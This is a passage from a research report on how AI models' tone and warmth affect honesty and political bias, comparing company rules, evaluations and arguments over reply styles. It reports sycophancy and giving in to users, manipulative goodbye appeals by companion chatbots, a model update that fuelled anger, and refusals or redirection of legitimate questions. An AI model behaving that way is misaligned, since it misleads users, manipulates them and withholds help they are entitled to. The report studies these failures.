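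The results were better when the tone was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm with people seeking emotional support. Honesty then rose by 20 points in one model and fell by 6 and 8 points in the other two, but all the models remained highly sycophantic. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues rewarded a model directly for empathy, and it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

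Emotional messages do not always make models less reliable. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions, honesty improved in all six model versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. One model sometimes referred users to crisis support instead of answering their medical question.

### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

Warm system prompts can also reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that these prompts caused smaller and less consistent losses than training models to be warm, although accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs. In Shi and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content avoided this loss and had the highest trivia score of any prompt they tried.

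Newer models also show that an AI can be both honest and kind. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. Another AI judged separately whether the model was sycophantic and whether it responded appropriately to the user's feelings and choices. The table shows how often two of the models failed under three different system prompts.

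| Model | System prompt | Sycophantic | Responded poorly to feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

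The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy but made the models more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had shared. The combined prompt mostly fixed this problem but left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might not work as well elsewhere. They also measured whether models gave in to users, which is only one aspect of accuracy.

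On this evidence, warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The risk comes mainly from training a model to be warm in every reply, including those where it should contradict the user. Small models can also lose accuracy from fine-tuning, whatever the tone. The size of the risk in today's best models is uncertain, because Pulipaka and colleagues changed only these models' prompts, and the two studies of warmth training used older or smaller models. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but have not tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

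## What tone do AI companies train their assistants to use on political questions?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to be polite to people across the political spectrum, avoid sharing political opinions, present the main views fairly and correct false claims without lecturing. Their published rules and tests cover stance in much more detail than tone. The most direct evidence on tone is an OpenAI test in which emotionally charged questions made its models more biased, sometimes because the models amplified the user's political language.

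### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains more detailed rules on tone than the one that replaced it a year later.

Under the 2025 rules, the assistant should answer factual questions with the best-supported evidence. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should give context without taking a side, but it should clearly condemn slavery and genocide. When there are several serious views, it should present the strongest arguments for each, with space in proportion to how widely the view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it can reply that it has no opinion and offer to explain the different views.

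Some sample replies show which tones OpenAI wants to avoid. When someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves of a reply that begins "Absolutely!" It rejects a polite reply that dwells on the nation's failings, because this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. It also criticizes the "overly moralistic tone" of a reply that steers a user away from dog breeders.

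By default, the assistant should sound like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend." It should be warm without being "saccharine" or "lapsing into therapy speak."

The assistant can explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not issue a "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. Trying to persuade may add little, because the inform-only chatbot in *Just the Facts* reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as the persuasive one. Users can still ask to be persuaded. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," OpenAI wants the assistant to argue for taxes.

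The rule against sycophancy allows the assistant to acknowledge a user's view and "empathize with why the user might think that" without endorsing it. The assistant should not change its stance just to agree, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

One sample reply is to a user who is frustrated that their parents grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. In the preferred version, the assistant acknowledges that the punishment feels harsh but does not criticize the parents. The same approach to politics would mean acknowledging a user's anger about immigration without endorsing an accusation against immigrants or the government.

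Many of these rules are only defaults. A user or developer can explicitly override the rules on neutrality and sycophancy. The assistant can drop the rules on warmth and professionalism even without an explicit instruction if the context calls for it, such as when a user greets it with "yooooooooo." A developer can tell the model to oppose affirmative action, and users of that developer's app may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI does not allow third parties to introduce biases that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

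### Fewer written rules on style

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the detailed guidance on style. Care now includes paying attention to people's circumstances and following social and professional norms.

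In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar overall but criticizes OpenAI for removing the sections called "love humanity" and "be curious," along with a mention of kindness. Mowshowitz thinks these are values and that OpenAI was wrong to treat them as matters of style.

The change probably leaves the tone of political replies more to the model's judgment. A norm such as professional courtesy rules out insults but does not specify how much sympathy to show an angry voter.

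In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified its rules on false claims by adding guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An example would be "Why are there no limits on who can buy a gun?"

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's goal as "political even-handedness." It says Claude should be accurate, avoid volunteering political opinions and use neutral rather than loaded terms. If a user asks for the case for a position, Claude should be able to describe it in a way the position's supporters would recognize and accept.

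Anthropic asks Claude to engage respectfully with different perspectives and avoid unsolicited judgment or persuasion. Anthropic does not want people to feel "patronized or pressured." These instructions include no separate rule for angry users.

Anthropic also publishes some of the character traits it has used in training since early 2024, written in Claude's voice. One is to come across as "thoughtful and fair to everyone I interact with." Another is that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives." By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 Spec described an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking."

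The political chatbots in Hruschka and Appel's experiments made people's opinions more moderate, but they argued against every participant's view without being asked. Neither company's rules would normally produce a chatbot that does this, even in a gentle tone.

Anthropic also guides Claude with a "constitution," a set of written principles. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. As with OpenAI, developers who build products on the model have more freedom and can configure Claude to express their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

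### Pressure from the US government

American companies also have a political reason to show that their models are neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its work on even-handedness as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI."

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order does not directly regulate the assistants that the public uses. Its two principles concern accuracy and stance, so a model could meet both and still be cold or sarcastic.

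### How the rules get into a model

Publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. Developers use several methods to turn written rules into behavior, often in combination.

One training method is to give the model examples of good replies, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to make models warmer in their experiment. The Model Spec illustrates its rules with many pairs of good and bad replies.

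Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply is scored, and the model is adjusted to produce more replies like those that scored well. Anthropic uses it for what it calls character training, where replies score higher the more closely they match chosen traits. A trait such as fairness can therefore influence answers to questions that nobody wrote an example for.

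Developers can also put their rules in the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps, including *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It had recently added its rules on even-handedness to the prompt when it described its political tests in 2025. It said the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

ChatGPT's tone changes often. According to OpenAI's release notes, a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, and an update in February made its tone "more measured and grounded." In March, OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant less likely to use teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Users can also choose a basic style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emojis. Findings about ChatGPT's tone may therefore apply only to the month and settings in which it was tested.

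### When users prefer what the rules forbid

OpenAI said that its March 2026 changes to tone, relevance and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. Users can point out real problems, such as needless warnings, but they can also reward agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many users prefer a sycophantic AI.

One reason OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives for avoiding sycophancy is that it erodes trust. That may be true over months or years, but in Naveed and Fain's experiment people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one. A company that judged replies mainly by user ratings could therefore train its model to be sycophantic despite having a rule against it.

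The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." OpenAI's models still fall short, as Pulipaka and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra showed. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

### How OpenAI tests for political bias

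OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. OpenAI chose 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates, then wrote five versions of a question on each: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged.

The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization," and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded."

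The tested model answers each question, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answer by following detailed instructions that OpenAI refined using sample objective answers. The grader checks for five kinds of bias and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias.

The table gives an invented example of each kind, as it might appear in a reply to the user who wants stricter gun laws because "there are basically no limits on who can buy a gun."

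| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for | Possible biased reply |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond correcting facts | "That's the usual anti-gun 'argument.'" |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | "Yes, and it's a disgrace that politicians allow this slaughter!" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I believe we need much stricter gun laws." |
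| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out or playing down a legitimate view | Three arguments for stricter laws and none against |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason | "I can't discuss gun laws." |

Of the five categories, invalidation and escalation are the closest to tone, though both also involve stance. The other three are mainly about opinions, evidence and willingness to answer.

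OpenAI's models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. Similarly, Elbouanani and colleagues, who tested other companies' models, found that those models accepted left-wing users' arguments more readily.

When the models were biased, they most often gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language. They rarely dismissed the user's view or refused to answer. The uneven coverage may affect people's opinions more than the heated language does, given what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts.

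The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30% and performed better on charged questions. The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it does not measure how often political replies are biased.

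The test also can't show whether the models were responding to the user's emotion or to the content of the question, because the charged questions were not only angrier than the mild ones but also more extreme, and they contained more accusations. To find out, OpenAI could ask the same question once calmly and once angrily.

Acceptable mirroring is also hard to distinguish from escalation. OpenAI says a model "may mirror the user's tone" as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. An indignant reply to an indignant user could follow that rule, yet a grader might reasonably mark it down for escalation.

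GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. OpenAI also intended to use the test for training, so later models could improve partly by learning what the grader rewards.

### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

Anthropic tests a model by comparing its replies to matching requests from opposite political sides, such as a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks that include persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes.

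Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures. The main one was even-handedness, meaning whether both requests got equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it gave one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The other two measures were whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

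| Model | Company | System prompt used in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equally even-handed. Opposing views were acknowledged most often in replies from Claude Opus 4.1, at 46%, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

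The comparison between companies is rough because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to show the behavior the test measured, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. GPT-5's lower score may therefore be weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves for ordinary users.

A Claude grader might also favor Claude. To check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the replies, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The AI graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

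This test measures tone only indirectly, since a model that was equally cold or equally gushing to both sides could get a high score. It covers mainly US politics. It also tests only single replies, so it can't show what happens when a user gets angrier over a long conversation.

All the models in both companies' tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents more general tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec as a whole, including its rules on style. *SpecEval* (2025) describes another general test, an outside audit that checks a company's models against its written rules. The audit uses the company's own models as judges, so the company can't easily blame a failure on an outsider's idea of good behavior.

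### What outside researchers found in 2026

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a much larger test of stance, run by a Chalmers-led team before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok complete 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. This produced just over 148,000 texts.

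The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, then compared the results with the positions of the Swedish parties. The models didn't clearly favor any party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Grok was the exception, with clearly different positions on migration, crime and gender.

Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok. According to Johansson, Musk has said that Grok should be more in line with his own political views. That aim is very different from the neutrality OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

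Yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because a model can argue either side equally well when asked and still favor one side when left to choose. In the Swedish study, too, the models largely followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal. The studies also covered different countries and may have used different versions of Grok.

A model in the political middle isn't necessarily neutral, since recommending a moderate tax increase is still taking a position. The classification also doesn't measure tone, since friendly and contemptuous texts opposing the same proposal would both count as negative.

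Just before the US midterm elections, a team at Princeton University tested how a model's answers change as it accumulates information about a user, which the Chalmers researchers did not do. The team also looked at tone. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. It sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied even when the memory setting stayed the same. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

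With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. The answers showed no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the slant seemed to come from what they emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

ChatGPT therefore almost never broke the rule against taking sides in the way users would notice most easily. The slight change in emphasis is closer to what OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage. The audit only compared ChatGPT's tone with memory on and off, so it does not show whether that tone was suitable. Its questions were also calm, whereas OpenAI's own test found the most bias when users were angry.

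## What are the arguments for and against each tone an assistant could be trained to use?

An assistant could be plain and informative, stay receptive while disagreeing, match the user's emotion, or use whatever tone the user chooses. Receptive disagreement can be defended best against criticism, provided the assistant claims no feelings of its own and doesn't soften the facts. But some critics think its aim of making political opponents get along can be the wrong one.

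### One angry user, four replies

Suppose a user writes, "They stole this election! Thousands of dead people voted in my county, and my mother got sent home because her polling place ran out of ballots!"

In this invented case, the claim about dead voters is false. The county compared its ballots with death records and found three cast in dead people's names. But the polling place did run out of ballots for two hours, and officials turned voters away.

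| Rule | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Plain and informative | "The county checked its ballots against death records and found three cast in dead people's names, too few to change the result. Your mother's polling place did run out of ballots for two hours, and officials turned eligible voters away. She can complain to the state election office." |
| Receptive while disagreeing | "Your mother's polling place did run out of ballots for two hours, and officials turned eligible voters away. I can see why you'd doubt the result after that. I disagree about the dead voters, though. The county checked its ballots against death records and found three, too few to change the result. Your mother can complain to the state election office." |
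| Matching the user's emotion | "That's outrageous! Her polling place ran out of ballots for two hours, and officials turned eligible voters away! She should complain to the state election office today! But dead people didn't decide this. The county checked its ballots against death records and found three, too few to change the result!" |
| Whatever the user chooses | Any of the above, or another style from the settings menu, such as a blunt reply that begins "No, dead people didn't steal the election." |

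The three full replies give the same facts and reject the same claim. Existing chatbots may already use roughly the receptive tone. Mihm's newspaper column *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026) describes a Brennan Center for Justice report that found chatbots gently pushed back on theories of election fraud.

### Plain and informative

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, comes closest to recommending a plain assistant. Its report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) suggests that every chatbot should offer an option without "social and emotional layers," possibly as the default.

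Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. The report lists 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five areas: the use of personal data, misleading information, tactics to keep people engaged, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. Several involve tone, such as faking a capacity the chatbot lacks, like empathy, or "playacting," for example by seeming disappointed when a user wants to leave. The list also includes sycophancy and "selective framing," which means emphasizing some information and leaving out the rest.

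A plain assistant avoids the emotional patterns on this list and may lose little persuasive power. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot that simply informed people changed their beliefs about as much as a friendlier one. But a plain reply can still frame an issue selectively, for example by leaving out the ballot shortage.

Another worry is that calm wording can make a grave wrong sound like a mere difference of opinion. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, make a similar criticism of social media companies, arguing that many platforms promote civil conversation instead of judging between movements for racial equality and the backlash against them. They also warn that reducing emotional content can hurt pro-democratic movements, which often rely on moral appeals.

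This criticism would apply to an assistant's reply that said "ballot availability was limited at some locations." That sentence is accurate and calm, but it hides the fact that people lost their chance to vote. The plain reply in the table avoids this problem because "officials turned eligible voters away" states the wrong directly. The criticism is therefore a good reason to avoid euphemisms, but a weaker reason to avoid a calm tone.

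A plain tone can also make users feel ignored, so they may stop reading, and better wording can't fully fix this. The plain reply corrects the user before it mentions the mother, and it never acknowledges that the user is upset. In the accuracy-first tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models often ignored or misrepresented what users had shared.

### Receptive while still disagreeing

In *Designed to Agree* (2026), Lena Slachmuijlder, an adviser at the peacebuilding organization Search for Common Ground, argues that chatbots should challenge users constructively instead of simply affirming them. Slachmuijlder cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished AI were better at offering alternative views and corrections. However, people don't always choose what they say they want. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, just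 over half of the participants preferred the sycophantic AI.

Slachmuijlder also relies on Hruschka and Appel's experiments, but their receptive chatbot moderated opinions no more than their unreceptive one. The better argument for receptiveness is that the unreceptive chatbot seemed to leave people colder towards their opponents. Avoiding extra hostility matters in the election example because the people the user blames may include local poll workers.

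#### Is it deceptive?

Some critics think a machine without feelings should not express empathy. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) notes that faking emotion can count as manipulative among humans, and that the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines with an emotional façade.

The psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. A sugar pill can make patients feel better, but that doesn't settle whether doctors should prescribe it. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy.

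*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that when a person shows empathy, we learn something about how close they are to us and how they will treat us in the future. This may be missing when a chatbot shows empathy. A friend who says "I'm so sorry about your mother" might drive her to the polls next time, but the same words from a chatbot don't imply any future help.

On the other side, *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that expressions of empathy can help people feel understood, whether or not the AI feels anything. The paper compares this to caring about a fictional character on television. But it also says that using empathic AI without telling people what it is is "dishonest and manipulative".

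An assistant that is open about being an AI may seem less empathic. According to the research review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but they rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it.

Many users already seem to know that the empathy is simulated. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. They described empathy as a mix of understanding, sharing a feeling, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought AI could not share their feelings or care about them as a person would, but they felt it understood their situation and helped.

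This suggests a practical limit on what a receptive assistant should say. An assistant that says "I can see why you'd doubt the result" claims some understanding, which these users were willing to credit to a chatbot. If it says "I'm heartbroken for your mother", it claims to have a feeling, which it doesn't need to do to disagree respectfully. Turkle's objection therefore applies much more to the second statement than to the first.

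#### Does a pleasant manner lower people's guard?

Knowing that the empathy is simulated may not protect people from its effects. Participants in a study by Cao and colleagues said they shared more sensitive information because a chatbot was understanding and helpful. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can influence people who know they are talking to an AI, and that emotional attachment may make them more vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation.

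One study examined companion chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners. When users tried to say goodbye, the chatbots responded with appeals to guilt or fear of missing out in 37% of conversations. These appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary courtesy, because a chatbot that begs someone to stay is very different from one that politely disagrees about an election. Joshi and colleagues also built their list from earlier research on websites, games and apps, and they did not test most of the possible harms they describe. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs and politics have found little evidence that rapport alone makes people accept claims.

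Privacy is the stronger concern. An angry user who feels understood may reveal how they voted, where they live and who they blame. A polite assistant can reduce this risk by not asking for details it doesn't need, and its developer can limit what it stores.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* raises a further concern, arguing that people will seek less empathy from each other, and give less, if an AI always offers it unconditionally. This applies more to people who regularly turn to AI for comfort than to someone who gets one considerate sentence before a correction.

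### Matching the user's emotion

Sometimes anger is a reasonable response, and an assistant that always answers it calmly could imply that the user is overreacting. Kreiss and McGregor defend angry and moral language in politics on these grounds. They support Black activists' rejection of "respectability politics," the expectation that people must be polite before others take their demands for equality seriously. Their argument would also count against an assistant that tries to calm every angry user, though they aren't writing about chatbots.

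Social norms also support some matching. In the Google DeepMind paper *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that the right behavior for an AI depends on the setting, as it does for people, who act differently with friends than at the office. By that standard, someone who hears that officials turned a voter away shouldn't answer in a flat, impersonal tone.

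The user in the example is angry about two things, but only one of them happened. A reply that begins "That's outrageous!" seems to support both the complaint and the accusation, and the correction that follows may come too late. Inzlicht and colleagues similarly worry that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behavior unless the AI expresses it with "moral discernment."

People tend to answer in the tone they receive, so an assistant that replies angrily could make an angry user angrier. According to Cao and colleagues, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had unintentionally begun "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions."

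A defender of matching could reply that the assistant should match how serious the wrong is, not how heatedly the user describes it, and only for the part of the user's account that is true. "Losing the chance to vote is a serious wrong" would pass this test, but it would fit equally well in the receptive reply. This is a good argument for using stronger words about graver wrongs, but it gives little reason to sound angry.

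### Whatever tone the user chooses

A tone that comforts one person can annoy another. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study wanted more control over when and how chatbots express empathy. Joshi and colleagues also favor letting users choose a style, with clear examples of what each choice would mean.

Leibo and colleagues make a more political argument for choice, although they don't discuss tone settings. They think societies hold together because people have ways of handling conflict, even though people never come to share the same goals. Aiming for a single set of values could let one group impose its values on the rest. A company that picks one tone for a billion people takes a small version of that risk, because groups differ in what they consider polite, cold or condescending.

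The danger of letting users choose an assistant's tone is that they may pick one that echoes their own views. Mihm's history of American media shows how choice can divide an audience. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few broadcasters gave most people much the same information. Cable television then let viewers pick channels that suited their politics, and the number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998. The internet extended this trend. Mihm thinks chatbots are now reversing it by giving everyone similar, middle-of-the-road answers, which risks a new groupthink.

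If so, letting people customize their assistants could bring the division back. Someone who selects "supportive" may expect only politeness but also get agreement, because training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. In the election example, a supportive assistant might leave out the death records.

Developers could let users choose the tone but not the facts, and check this by asking the same question under every setting and comparing the claims in the answers. Joshi and colleagues want independent tests of how much models flatter users, with public results. Such tests would show whether a company had separated tone from content. Present methods separate them only partly, since a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth still left more sycophancy than one that put accuracy first.

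Even if users can choose the tone, developers also have to decide how the assistant should answer an angry user who hasn't chosen one. Joshi and colleagues point out that people tend to accept default options.

### Is reducing polarization a proper aim?

Much of the argument for a receptive tone assumes that people should dislike their political opponents less. Kreiss and McGregor challenge this assumption, arguing that polarization often increases when a group demands equal rights, because the demand threatens people who benefit from the existing order. The civil rights movement divided Americans but also made the country more democratic. During the period of lower polarization that some researchers look back on, Southern states denied Black citizens basic political rights.

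Their criticism is partly about measurement. Feeling thermometers record how much two groups dislike each other but not what each group wants. A researcher who uses only this measure would have to treat hostility from white supremacists and from racial justice activists as the same problem.

Measures of issue polarization have a similar flaw. Suppose that in 1960, people in Alabama had rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that Black citizens should be able to vote on the same terms as white citizens. A chatbot that moved someone fully in favor (10) and someone fully opposed (0) to 5 would have eliminated the issue polarization between them by persuading both that Black citizens should have about half the voting rights of white citizens.

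As a recent example, Kreiss and McGregor also cite research that found white Democrats and white Republicans had perhaps never been further apart in their views on race, mainly because white Democrats had become more supportive of Black Americans. They consider this polarization good for democracy.

They accept that polarization becomes a problem when people no longer see their opponents as legitimate or trust them to hold free and fair elections. They also call Stop the Steal, the movement that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, anti-democratic, and say researchers should not equate it with Black Lives Matter. Their argument is therefore no reason to leave the false claim about dead voters uncorrected.

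One response to their objection is to aim for better conflict instead of less. In the interview *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), the researcher Jonathan Stray discusses how social media could move people towards more constructive conflict without suppressing it. For the user in the example, a constructive outcome might be an angry complaint and a campaign for more ballots. The user's opinions could stay just as strong, as long as they were based on what happened.

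Kreiss and McGregor would instead judge each side by its commitment to democracy and equality. That standard is hard to turn into a rule for an assistant because people disagree about which movements meet it. They judge the Republican Party harshly, and an assistant that did the same would lose many users' trust and break current company rules on neutrality. They could reply that treating both sides alike is also a political choice, one that favors whoever already has more power. Their objection works best as a limit on what an assistant should aim for. An assistant can be courteous to everyone without trying to make everyone agree.

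### Answering a question or moving people to the middle

An assistant that answers a question about election fraud may make someone's views less extreme as a side effect, but Walter's persuasive chatbot had instructions to move people to the midpoint of a scale. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) similarly distinguish AI that leads people to the facts from AI that tries to do more than answer questions.

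An instruction to reduce polarization gives the assistant a reason to be selective with facts. The ballot shortage was real, but mentioning it might make the user angrier, so the assistant would meet its goal better by playing it down. The middle is also the wrong target for a factual claim. The evidence does not support a compromise between the view that dead voters stole the election and the view that they didn't.

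Consent also matters. People who ask for information, such as whether dead people voted, or for persuasion, by writing "change my mind", have not asked a company to make them more moderate.

Even so, an assistant that only answers questions still influences people, and a developer needs some way to judge whether that influence is healthy.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. The change in their opinions suggests what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider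 an issue properly.

This standard is appealing because people only have to agree that the process is a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they disagree about which opinions are right.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, voting rules, energy and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, talked about travel.

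The system prompt only instructed the models not to reveal their name or maker. They had no instructions to persuade anyone or to use a particular tone. Participants read that they could use the chatbot as a "discussion partner" to explore their own views. Conversations averaged about 10 minutes.

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the discussions probably caused it.

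The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities.

The AI conversations did not bring the parties closer together. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points larger, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison. Opinions also became slightly more spread out overall, but not significantly more than in the control group.

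An invented example with two groups of equal size shows how the AI conversations could resemble the polls in one way but not the other.

| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After a deliberative poll | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| After talking with an AI | 9.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 7 |

Overall support rises by one point with either the deliberative poll or the AI, but the poll mostly moves opponents, while the AI mostly moves supporters. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain why the AI didn't narrow the partisan gap, though they didn't test this. It may also be that people in a deliberative poll meet real opponents, while a person alone with a chatbot chooses what to ask and can avoid the other side's best arguments.

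The standard assumes that the polls are fair, although someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no process is free of bias, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. All their data are American. The polls also have to be recent enough to be relevant, and they left out immigration because the facts had changed too much.

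Another assumption behind the benchmark is that an AI does well if it moves people's opinions in the same direction as a poll did. An AI could produce the same shift through flattery or invented evidence. It could also give people better information than the poll did and score worse because their opinions moved the other way. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

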